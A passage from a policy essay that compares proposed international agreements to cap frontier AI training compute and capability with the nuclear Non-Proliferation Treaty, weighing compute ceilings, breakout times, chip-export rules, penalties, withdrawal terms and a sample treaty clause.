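These are judgments, and many researchers think the danger of losing control is much smaller. A company selling office software is doing peaceful work by any definition, but Barnett and Scher think it is as likely to lose control of its systems as a government racing for dominance. They rate the risk of misuse higher for the companies, partly because they expect some developers to release very capable models for anyone to download. Inspectors could confirm that a developer's purpose is peaceful and still not know what the people who download its model will use it for.

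Civilian nuclear power can also cause disasters, as at Chernobyl in 1986. States dealt with that danger outside the NPT, and the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves responsibility with the country where the reactor stands. That arrangement is tolerable for an accident whose worst effects are mostly regional, but it would be much less so for an AI model that could spread across the internet, if such a model proved possible.

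A test of purpose would also forbid too much. An army that uses AI to schedule lorry repairs has a military purpose, but hardly anyone wants a treaty to ban that use.

### Forbidden capabilities

A treaty can forbid a technology whatever its purpose, as the NPT does with nuclear explosives, even those meant for digging canals. An AI treaty could likewise specify which systems nobody may build and leave states free to develop the rest, with a savings clause like Article IV confirming that freedom.

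*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the same institute, takes this approach. Its parties would promise not to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "by any means". They could pursue some weaker AI under international supervision. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, they would also promise not to "materially advance" towards superintelligence. This raises the old dispute over what counts as "manufacture" of a nuclear weapon in a harder form, because the delegates who argued in the 1960s about which steps to ban knew what the finished weapon was.

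Other proposals are narrower. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is about chips that could help prove how their owners use them. The paper suggests that states promise not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, while keeping most of the benefits of AI. It concedes that in the long term, checking such a promise would mean monitoring a state's entire research system, which is far more intrusive than nuclear safeguards.

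*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States avoid capabilities especially useful for overriding other states' sovereignty. It also proposes including respect for sovereignty in model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want a model to behave. A specification is weaker protection than a limit on capability, because training does not always produce the intended behaviour and the owner can retrain the model.

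Capabilities are also harder to measure than enrichment. Testers can show that a model can do something, but a failed test does not prove that it cannot, since a better prompt or more training may produce a different result. They also usually learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. Drafters therefore tend to favor things they can count beforehand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which is based on the NPT, relies on chip quotas and limits on training compute.

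Someone would also have to do the testing. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) saw no political will for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and noted that governments did not even mention an agency in the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy.

A ban on AI capabilities could also require states to give up more valuable peaceful uses than the NPT did. They gave up nuclear canal-digging easily, because ordinary machinery could do the job. Giving up models that find software flaws would leave hospitals and banks with worse defences. The companies trying to build superintelligence say they want it for medicine and economic growth, which are peaceful purposes by any definition. If a state wanted it for the same reasons, the other parties would have to convince that state that superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build, because questioning the state's motives would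 not answer its claim.

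## How would such a claim constrain limits on compute and capability?

No government has proposed a treaty that would cap frontier AI, so a claimed right can only be tested against schemes written by researchers. Four of these, from 2023 to 2026, differ considerably in how they treat a state that wants to develop AI.

### What the proposals would allow

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of a treaty limiting training compute. Its parties would ban any AI system, civilian or military, trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and would ban human-level AI regardless of how much compute its training used. Developers using between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules.

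The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has the same ceiling for new models but lets people keep using existing ones. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need prior approval. Within 120 days, each party would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips and accept monitoring of it. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement.

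Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries whose regulation of frontier AI met an international agency's standards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO's members and China have already signed an agreement to cap compute, and asks when and how the cap should end.

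| Proposal | States that stay out | Who can change the limit | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No ban on selling them chips | Yearly conference of the parties, and later an agency | Six months' notice |
| MIRI draft | Almost no AI chips; possible attack if they pursue superintelligence | The United States and China, by consensus | Twelve months' notice, and surrender of large clusters |
| Belfield | No large purchases of the most advanced chips | An international agency would shape the standards | Would end access to those chips |
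| Finke | Pressure to join | The parties, on a new organisation's proposal | Four months' notice; the agreement ends after five years unless the parties extend it |

Neither treaty text has a savings clause for peaceful AI. Miotti used the familiar formula, "Nothing in this Treaty affects the right of any State", but to protect a state's right to regulate AI more strictly than the treaty requires.

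A state that joined either treaty could not invoke a general right to AI to escape a limit it had accepted. The claim would matter while governments were deciding what to sign. After that, it would matter only if they had written such a right into the treaty, as the NPT's drafters did, and then disagreed about its meaning.

### The ceiling and the models already above it

MIRI's researchers set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP because they think models trained with less are safe with current methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10^24.

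The owners of those models could keep them, but newcomers could not train equally capable ones. This resembles the NPT's cut-off date, which let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep theirs. Miotti's treaty would avoid that inequality because it bans developing, possessing or using models above the ceiling, but its parties would have to switch off systems that many people already use.

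The inequality in the MIRI draft is milder than the NPT's. Anyone can download some of the models above the ceiling, including DeepSeek's R1, whereas no nuclear power gives away warheads. The leading developers also could not train larger models, and could put no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into an existing one, while the NPT let its five nuclear powers go on building weapons. However, a company that kept its best model private would not have to share it, so a country without a comparable model would depend on that company's terms for access during the freeze.

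The ceiling would also have to fall as methods improve. By the estimate MIRI uses, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to hold ability constant. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel should lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing. A government that accepted the original limit could find its national AI project unlawful a few years later.

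The MIRI draft lets the head of the agreement's technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members would be the United States and China. Other parties could recommend changes but not vote on them. Non-aligned states' complaint about the Nuclear Suppliers Group would apply more strongly here, since two states would make the rules for everybody.

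MIRI would restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips so that the limit need not fall so fast. That would shift the dispute from data centres to universities, where individuals' claim to do research, based on the right to share in science, is stronger than a government's claim to a large model.

### Civilian uses and the burden of proof

In the 1960s, the United States told its allies that the NPT dealt only with what it prohibited. The same is true of the MIRI draft only for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no permission. Above that level, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run in writing. Brazil, for example, would need two foreign governments' consent to train a medium-sized language model for its schools. An American company would also need both approvals, but one would come from its own government.

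The draft does leave research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities. The technical body may also exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the ceiling. But these exemptions are discretionary and either member of the Executive Council can veto them, whereas a state that claimed a right would want to be entitled to them.

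General-purpose models are the hardest case, since one model can tutor children, write software and help with research on its own successor. Miotti's treaty has no civilian exemption. The NPT treats nuclear explosives the same way, and the comparison is fair if a large model is dangerous in itself, but much less fair if size is only a rough sign of danger, which is all that a FLOP count provides.

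A limit on capability would not rely on compute as a rough indicator, but it could conflict more directly with a claimed right to peaceful AI. Finke mentions a possible ban on AI that can do a large fraction of today's mental work without supervision, but many governments would regard the use of such AI as economic development.

The proposals also differ from the NPT on the burden of proof. Under the test that William Foster gave the US Senate in 1968, others had to point to facts suggesting that a state wanted a bomb. In the MIRI draft, by contrast, any unauthorised training beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A government would have five days to explain itself after another party raised a concern, but nothing in the text provides that an innocent explanation would rebut the assumption.

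There is a good reason for this severity, since tests come after training and waiting for proof of danger could mean acting too late. That is a strong reason to check a run before it starts, but a weaker one to assume the worst about the purpose of a state that trained a translation model without filing the right report.

Miotti's lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP would put the burden of proof on far more people. It is a tenth of the level at which MIRI's researchers say models have so far appeared harmless.

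### Breakout from a civilian data centre

An H100 performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At full speed, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, far longer than a large data centre would need. For this reason, MIRI would not require owners to declare clusters of that size.

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
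| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 198 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

These times assume that every chip works without pause, and they leave out breakdowns, delays while chips exchange data, and the months engineers spend preparing a run. But even at a third of the assumed speed, 100,000 chips would reach the ceiling in about eight hours. A data centre that normally answers patients' questions could therefore exceed the treaty's limit in one night.

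The 16-chip threshold also has a weak point. The limit on further training of an existing model is 10^23 FLOP, which 16 chips could reach in about 72 days, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could download a powerful model and retrain it past the limit.

To get the one-year breakout time that the 2015 Iran deal aimed for, negotiators would have to limit a country to about 32 chips, too few for a national AI service. They also could not reduce the risk by shipping a stockpile abroad, as they can with enriched uranium, because the risk comes from the machines that provide the service. Civilian work does not use up chips as it does reactor fuel, so after a year of it they would still be available for a prohibited run.

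A finished model is roughly equivalent to a stock of low-enriched uranium, because a developer can continue training from a lawful model instead of starting again. This is a reason for MIRI's separate limit on further training.

The comparison is weakest on how much it takes to produce what is forbidden. Inspectors know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. A model trained with just over 10^24 FLOP would probably be no more dangerous than some that anyone can download today. If superintelligence took 10^28 FLOP, the 100,000 chips would need about three years to train it, or little more than a day if better methods cut the compute required a thousandfold.

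The 2.8 hours is the time needed to cross the ceiling, which MIRI deliberately set well below the dangerous level, so it does not mean that a large civilian data centre is hours away from catastrophe. But periodic inspections could not enforce the ceiling, because a state could cross it between two visits. The MIRI draft therefore requires continuous monitoring, and inspectors would have AI hardware switched off wherever they could not be sure how its owner was using it.

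That last rule would severely restrict a claimed right. Current chips have few built-in features for verifying how they are used, and the draft cites an estimate that robust ones would take two to five years to develop. A country could lose the use of its data centres because the inspectors' technology was not ready. By contrast, IAEA inspectors who cannot account for uranium report the gap to their Board and have no power to shut the reactor down.

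MIRI's researchers considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, which might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but rejected this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Keeping the chips and factories favours states that want to use AI, but it relies heavily on inspectors staying in place. A state with 100,000 chips that shut inspectors out for two and a half days could in theory match the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Belfield gives for OpenAI's GPT-4.

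### Chips for members only

The MIRI draft would by default let members sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members. Non-members would also need the technical body's authorisation to buy ordinary advanced chips, defined broadly enough to include those in modern phones. They could still rent computing in members' data centres, under monitoring, although the draft mentions ending this access if necessary.

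China would gain a good deal from this. It could expect approval for chip purchases that American rules now block, although no company would have to sell to it. Chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States could still keep them from China. China's objection to "exclusive groups" would lose much of its force if China were running the group. Governments that stayed out could then make the same objection, citing the same General Assembly votes against undue controls.

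Belfield instead expects an agency of American allies that excludes China. He concedes that critics may attack it as they attack the NPT, for creating an "unfair divide", and that large chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia could resent it. He answers that current American controls already shut China out of advanced chips, so certification would at least give it a way to regain access. This is a reasonable answer about access, but it does not address the complaint that rivals would set the certification standards.

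Belfield's scheme is also stricter than the NPT, on which it is modelled. Article III of the treaty requires only safeguards on exports, though he describes it as stopping exports to states that inspectors have not found compliant. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer precedent because it adds conditions of sale.

A non-member that was refused chips would still be free to develop AI, but that freedom would be of little practical use, just as Iran's freedom to enrich uranium would be of little use without centrifuges.

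### Penalties and exit

Unlike the NPT, MIRI's proposed agreement specifies what a violator would lose. Its Executive Council could require a violator to give up its AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

Any party could take such actions as a last resort, against members and non-members alike, and the other parties would agree not to treat them as aggression. The draft bases this on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers responses to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Parties may waive their own complaints in advance but not those of a state that never joined, and the Charter prevails over other treaties in any case. The draft cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but they are better evidence that governments take such actions than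 that the law allows them. A state under threat would do better to rely on the Charter than on a right to AI.

A state that left the agreement would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during its year's notice. By contrast, if Iran left the NPT, it would keep its nuclear plants, though other states might attack them. MIRI's researchers included the requirement because one departure could restart the AI race, but it means a state would put its whole AI industry at risk by joining. A government that valued its freedom to develop AI might well prefer not to join.

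Finke ranks preserving sovereignty second among four aims, behind accurately judging when the risks have fallen, arguing that signatories who cannot leave are more likely to cheat. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider began building one, signatories would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

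This gives a holdout more influence than its legal claim does. A state with enough chips could give every member a reason to leave merely by staying outside.

The five-year term in Finke's proposal also answers the objection, which arose over the Security Council's order to Iran, that a temporary limit can become permanent. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, and either the United States or China could keep the ceiling where it was. Under Finke's plan, the limits would continue only by agreement. However, as Finke acknowledges of any fixed term, developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the five years preparing to race.

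### Whether the claim matters without chips

A right to develop frontier AI may do little to constrain limits on compute and capability, because only a few states could exercise it. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear dual-use goods that suppliers control, whereas one to three companies control many steps in making AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer cannot become independent by stockpiling them. On this view, a handful of governments could enforce a limit even if other states claimed a right to develop the technology.

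This is convincing at the frontier, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below the frontier and would affect many more states. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 1,000 chips would cost around $31 million, before buildings and electricity, and could reach that limit in 12 days. India's AI programme has about forty times that budget. Dozens of governments, and many universities and companies, could afford to exceed the limit, so they would lose something by accepting it. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would not affect most of them, though by MIRI's reasoning it would also be much less safe.

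Control of the supply chain also does little about chips that countries already own. MIRI's researchers think that intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate. The agreement would rely on each country's own police, sales records and whistleblowers to find these smaller clusters. A government that thought the rules discriminated against it could sign under pressure and then make little effort to find them.

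The advantage may not last, either. Belfield judged in 2024 that chipmaking independent of the American-led supply chain was years if not decades away, but conceded that controls encourage countries to attempt it and to find ways of training with less computing. The MIRI draft notes that China already makes some notable AI chips. It also estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

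## How could an agreement limit frontier AI and still answer the claim?

If the next country could catch up within a couple of years, the United States and China could not limit frontier AI on their own for long. They would need signatures from governments that have spent decades defending their claim to access technology. Nuclear negotiators have tried most ways of answering that claim, from ignoring it to sharing the technology.

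### Leaving rights out

Negotiators could write the limits and say nothing about rights. States would lose little legally, because they keep any freedom that an agreement does not remove. The parties would also avoid decades of argument over a word like "inalienable". Miotti and MIRI both drafted their treaties this way. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, has a draft preamble in which the parties are "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, but this wording does not commit them to share anything.

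The history of the NPT suggests that other governments would not accept an AI agreement that ignored the claimed right to peaceful technology, since the treaty's sponsors had to add Article IV to win signatures. The article's promise of exchange was vague. AI negotiators who expect the same demand could draft their answer more carefully.

### Benefits without the capability

A state can also give up a dangerous technology in return for its products. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) did this in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009). Article 7 of the agreement, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), bars the UAE from enriching uranium or reprocessing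 spent fuel on its territory. In return for this absolute commitment, the United States promises only that it "shall endeavor" to ensure a reliable supply of reactor fuel.

Article 12 repeats the "inalienable right" from the NPT, so the UAE kept the right while promising not to use part of it. The UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* describes the promise as voluntary. Article 7 covers any enrichment plant in the UAE, whoever builds it, although critics quoted in Arms Control Today objected that the restriction did not apply to other suppliers, such as France. However, only the United States could act on a breach, by ending cooperation and taking back what it supplied.

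President Obama told Congress that the agreement could be a model for the region. Saudi Arabia refused similar terms for more than a decade, arguing that they treat NPT members unequally, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026). In July 2026 the Trump administration signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that omits those terms. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, reports that the two countries will spend two years studying enrichment in Saudi Arabia. If both then agree, Saudi Arabia could enrich to 5 per cent, and to 20 per cent after a further study. It does not have to accept an additional protocol. The administration sent the agreement to Congress for review on 24 August.

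The UAE had anticipated this in 2009, when the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. The UAE therefore now has good grounds to ask for the Saudi terms. A state that gave up training frontier models in return for access to them would want the same protection, but then one exception for an ally could reopen every other agreement.

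### Sharing the capability

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to enrich uranium through a jointly owned company, Urenco. The three governments supervise the company and check its technology and operations for proliferation risks, according to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*. The anti-nuclear group WISE says the German pilot plant was built in the Netherlands "for political reasons". West Germany therefore had a share in an enrichment industry before Urenco opened a plant in the country, at Gronau in 1985.

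The partners later let other countries take part without giving away the technology. When Urenco planned a plant in the United States, the three governments allowed it to pass on the classified information needed to obtain American licences, under an agreement published by the Dutch government (1990). France joined through a company that used Urenco's centrifuge technology under licence and was owned equally by Urenco and the French firm Areva, according to a treaty published by the UK Government.

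Urenco's weak point was a Dutch subcontractor, where A. Q. Khan worked in the 1970s before taking centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Bannink's *Urenco 1970‒2020* treats Khan's smuggling network as part of the company's history. Iran's first centrifuges were based on those designs. Urenco kept three governments to their commitments, but it also helped create the nuclear programme that the IAEA was inspecting in Iran thirty years later.

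Proposals to repeat the idea in the Persian Gulf have stalled over who would control the plant. In 2007 Saudi Arabia suggested a consortium that would enrich uranium for the region in a neutral country, but Iran would not give up its own plants in exchange. When American and Iranian negotiators discussed a consortium in 2025, Iran insisted that enrichment continue on its soil.

Iran had reason to distrust a share in a foreign plant. In the 1970s it lent money to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and bought a right to part of its output. After the 1979 revolution Iran and France quarrelled over the contract, and Iran eventually recovered the loan but received no uranium. Part-ownership protects a state only if its partners cannot withhold the product. Keeping the plant in Iran would solve that problem, but it would leave the other partners' centrifuges in a country that might seize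 them.

### Four AI versions

The simplest AI counterpart to the UAE's bargain is guaranteed use of another country's models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) explains why mid-sized countries might refuse it. A foreign provider could cut off service, hold back its best models or copy sensitive data. But a country that avoided foreign models could fall behind economically and militarily.

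The paper proposes a joint laboratory modelled on Airbus or the physics centre CERN. Members would pool chips, researchers and data at a few main sites, and share licences to the results. The case rests mostly on cost. The paper projects that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computers for it about $21 billion, more than almost any of these countries would spend alone. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But the laboratory would still need chips, many of them from American companies.

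The blueprint is a plan for building frontier models, not limiting them, so a new laboratory could add another competitor to the race. The laboratory would fit inside an agreement only if it kept to the common ceiling or were the only one allowed to exceed it. Finke considers a single global project as a possible condition for relaxing limits, but warns that the project could become powerful compared with any one member. If the limits could be relaxed only once a particular state joined the project, that state could keep them in force by refusing.

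The model would be harder to guard than Urenco's technology, because a partner that left the laboratory with a copy would have the finished product, while one that left Urenco with drawings would still have had to build factories. The members would probably keep the model at one site and let everyone use it remotely, which brings back the Eurodif problem for the members that do not host it.

Models that anyone can download avoid that dependence. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting them would hurt poorer countries most, since only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer AI chips. Restrictions could also push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services. Gomes would regulate the chips instead, starting with three rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs, the most capable models would run only on approved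 machines, and machines would check in periodically or lose some of their performance. Regional bodies, such as the African Union or Mercosur, would check compliance.

Gomes says these rules would not restrict what people build or how they deploy it. This is hard to reconcile with the second rule, because people could not freely copy a model tied to approved machines. In practice, the scheme would protect open release below the frontier. It would also take years to work, since most chips already in use lack the necessary features.

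Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to countries that meet an agency's standards comes closest to a freedom to build. A country that qualified could train its own models, and one that lost its certification could regain it by complying. The agency would also help members with skills and computing, much as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. But he suggests that future chips might slow down or stop unless another party regularly renewed their digital certificates, a kind of control that no centrifuge supplier has over machines it has already delivered.

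| Scheme | What a state wanting its own frontier model gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to foreign models | Use of strong models at low cost | A model it controls, or protection if the provider breaks its word |
| Joint laboratory | A share in a frontier model and a vote on its use | Sole control; independence from chip suppliers |
| Supervised open models | A model it can run and adapt at home | The means to train one; probably the most capable models |
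| Chips in return for inspection | The means to train its own model, within the rules | A say in the rules, unless the agency grants one; certainty that the chips will keep working |

### Conditions, penalties and time limits

If negotiators include a right, they can avoid the gap that caused so much trouble in Article IV. The UAE agreement makes the right subject to Articles I and II "as well as the safeguards required by Article III". It also defines "peaceful purposes" to exclude any military purpose, but allows a military base to draw electricity from the grid. For AI, the useful conditions would be a training limit and inspections, because a model's purpose is hard to check.

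The conditions also have to cover the whole programme. The extra inspections in the Saudi agreement apply only to sites where Saudi Arabia works with the United States, so the Arms Control Association worries that inspectors may be unable to investigate suspicions elsewhere. An AI clause should therefore cover every large cluster in a country, including those with no foreign chips.

A list of conditions is of limited use unless the parties also agree on what follows a breach. The UAE agreement is more specific than the NPT on this point. After a material violation, or a serious breach of an IAEA safeguards agreement, the other party may stop cooperating, end the agreement on 90 days' notice and demand its equipment back at fair market value. That party must consider whether the violation was deliberate and, if it was not, try to give the violator a reasonable time to correct it. This is a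 sensible model, but it leaves the injured party to judge the case and provides no way for a deliberate violator to restore cooperation.

The same limit for every state would answer the complaint about discrimination most directly. The leading states would give up the most, since they would have to stop where the others stop. Unequal limits have a poor record. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Resentment of the lower limit was one of several reasons, along with its ambitions in China.

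An equal limit on each training run would still leave countries very unequal. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that known American AI clusters had computing power equal to about 1.08 million H100 chips in October 2025, against 79,000 for the rest of the G7 combined. American companies could run nearly fourteen times as many permitted projects at once as companies in those other countries. A cap on each country's total would address this, but negotiators would have to choose between equal caps and caps proportional to population or wealth, and each choice would favour different states.

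Time limits make any of these bargains easier to accept. The NPT's first term was 25 years. As that term neared its end in 1995, the non-nuclear-weapon states could bargain over extending the treaty, and their gains included principles on peaceful use and disarmament. After the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, those states no longer had a deadline to bargain with.

The UAE agreement shows that negotiators need to check which provisions continue after an agreement expires. It lasts 30 years, but its ban on enrichment continues for as long as the UAE has any nuclear material or equipment covered by the main controls. Article 12, on the inalienable right, does not continue. The UAE would still have its right under the NPT, but the omission shows that the drafters cared more about preserving the ban than Article 12.

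Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved. Under his five-year plan, if the parties could not agree on conditions for relaxing the AI limits, they could extend the limits for two more years or end them. A party that wanted the limits to end could refuse to agree.

### A sample clause

A clause that combined these choices might read as follows.

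> 1. Nothing in this Agreement affects the right of any Party to develop and use artificial intelligence, as long as it keeps to the training limit in Article 2 and accepts the inspections in Article 3.
>
> 2. The training limit is the same for every Party. It lapses after five years unless the Parties renew it.
>
> 3. A Party that already has a model trained above the limit shall offer every Party in good standing access to it for civilian use, on published terms. This paragraph does not require any Party to hand over a model or sell chips.
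>
> 4. If the Board finds, by a two-thirds majority, that a Party has exceeded the limit or refused inspection, it may suspend that Party's access under paragraph 3 and its purchases of AI chips from other Parties.
>
> 5. The suspension ends when inspectors report that the Party has corrected the breach and that they know of no undeclared cluster. It also ends after two years unless the Board renews it.
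>
> 6. A Party has not refused inspection if an armed attack makes inspection unsafe, but it must still report where its chips are.

If inspectors found that a state had trained a model above the limit at a hidden site, and rivals then bombed its data centres, the state would be roughly in Iran's position, and it and its critics could both cite the same words in support.

| Words | The accused state's reading | Its critics' reading |
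|---|---|---|
| "Nothing in this Agreement affects the right" | The right is older than the agreement, so no suspension can touch it | Export controls and Security Council orders rest on other law and remain in force |
| "so long as" | The hidden site loses protection, but the state's other data centres keep it | The state loses protection for all its AI work until it complies |
| "access ... on published terms" | Sanctions that block payment break the promise | The terms may include identity checks and limits on use |
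| "a two-thirds majority" | Two-thirds of all the Board's members | Two-thirds of the votes cast |
| "know of no undeclared cluster" | Inspectors must name a suspicious site or lift the suspension | Inspectors must first be able to look wherever they need to |
| "makes inspection unsafe" | The danger lasts until the attackers promise not to return | The exception ends when the bombing stops |

The voting rule could decide the case. The three main IAEA Board resolutions against Iran, in 2005, 2025 and 2026, won 22, 19 and 23 votes on the 35-member Board, with most of the other members abstaining. All three would pass under a rule requiring two-thirds of the votes cast, but fail under one requiring two-thirds of all members, which is 24 votes. Governments that expected to be accused would press the drafters for the stricter rule.

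Better wording could also settle the dispute over "so long as". Paragraph 4 already lists what the Board may suspend, and adding that a breach has no other effect on the right would rule out the critics' reading. The critics would probably resist this change, because a state in breach could then keep training models below the limit with the chips it already had.

Paragraph 5 is harder to repair. Inspectors cannot prove that a country has no hidden cluster, so the drafters have to decide whether to give the accused state the benefit of the doubt. The wording does so, since inspectors who know of no hidden cluster must say so. The state's critics would reply that inspectors know of none because the state has kept them out. Requiring a year of full access before the report would meet that objection, but a state that had just been bombed might fear that the inspectors' records would help its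 enemies choose the next targets.

Paragraph 6 raises the same fear because it requires the state to report where its chips are. The drafters could let the state give the inspectors a sealed list, which they would open when they could safely visit. That protects the state only if it trusts the inspectors to keep the list secret, and Iran's government has said that it does not trust the IAEA.
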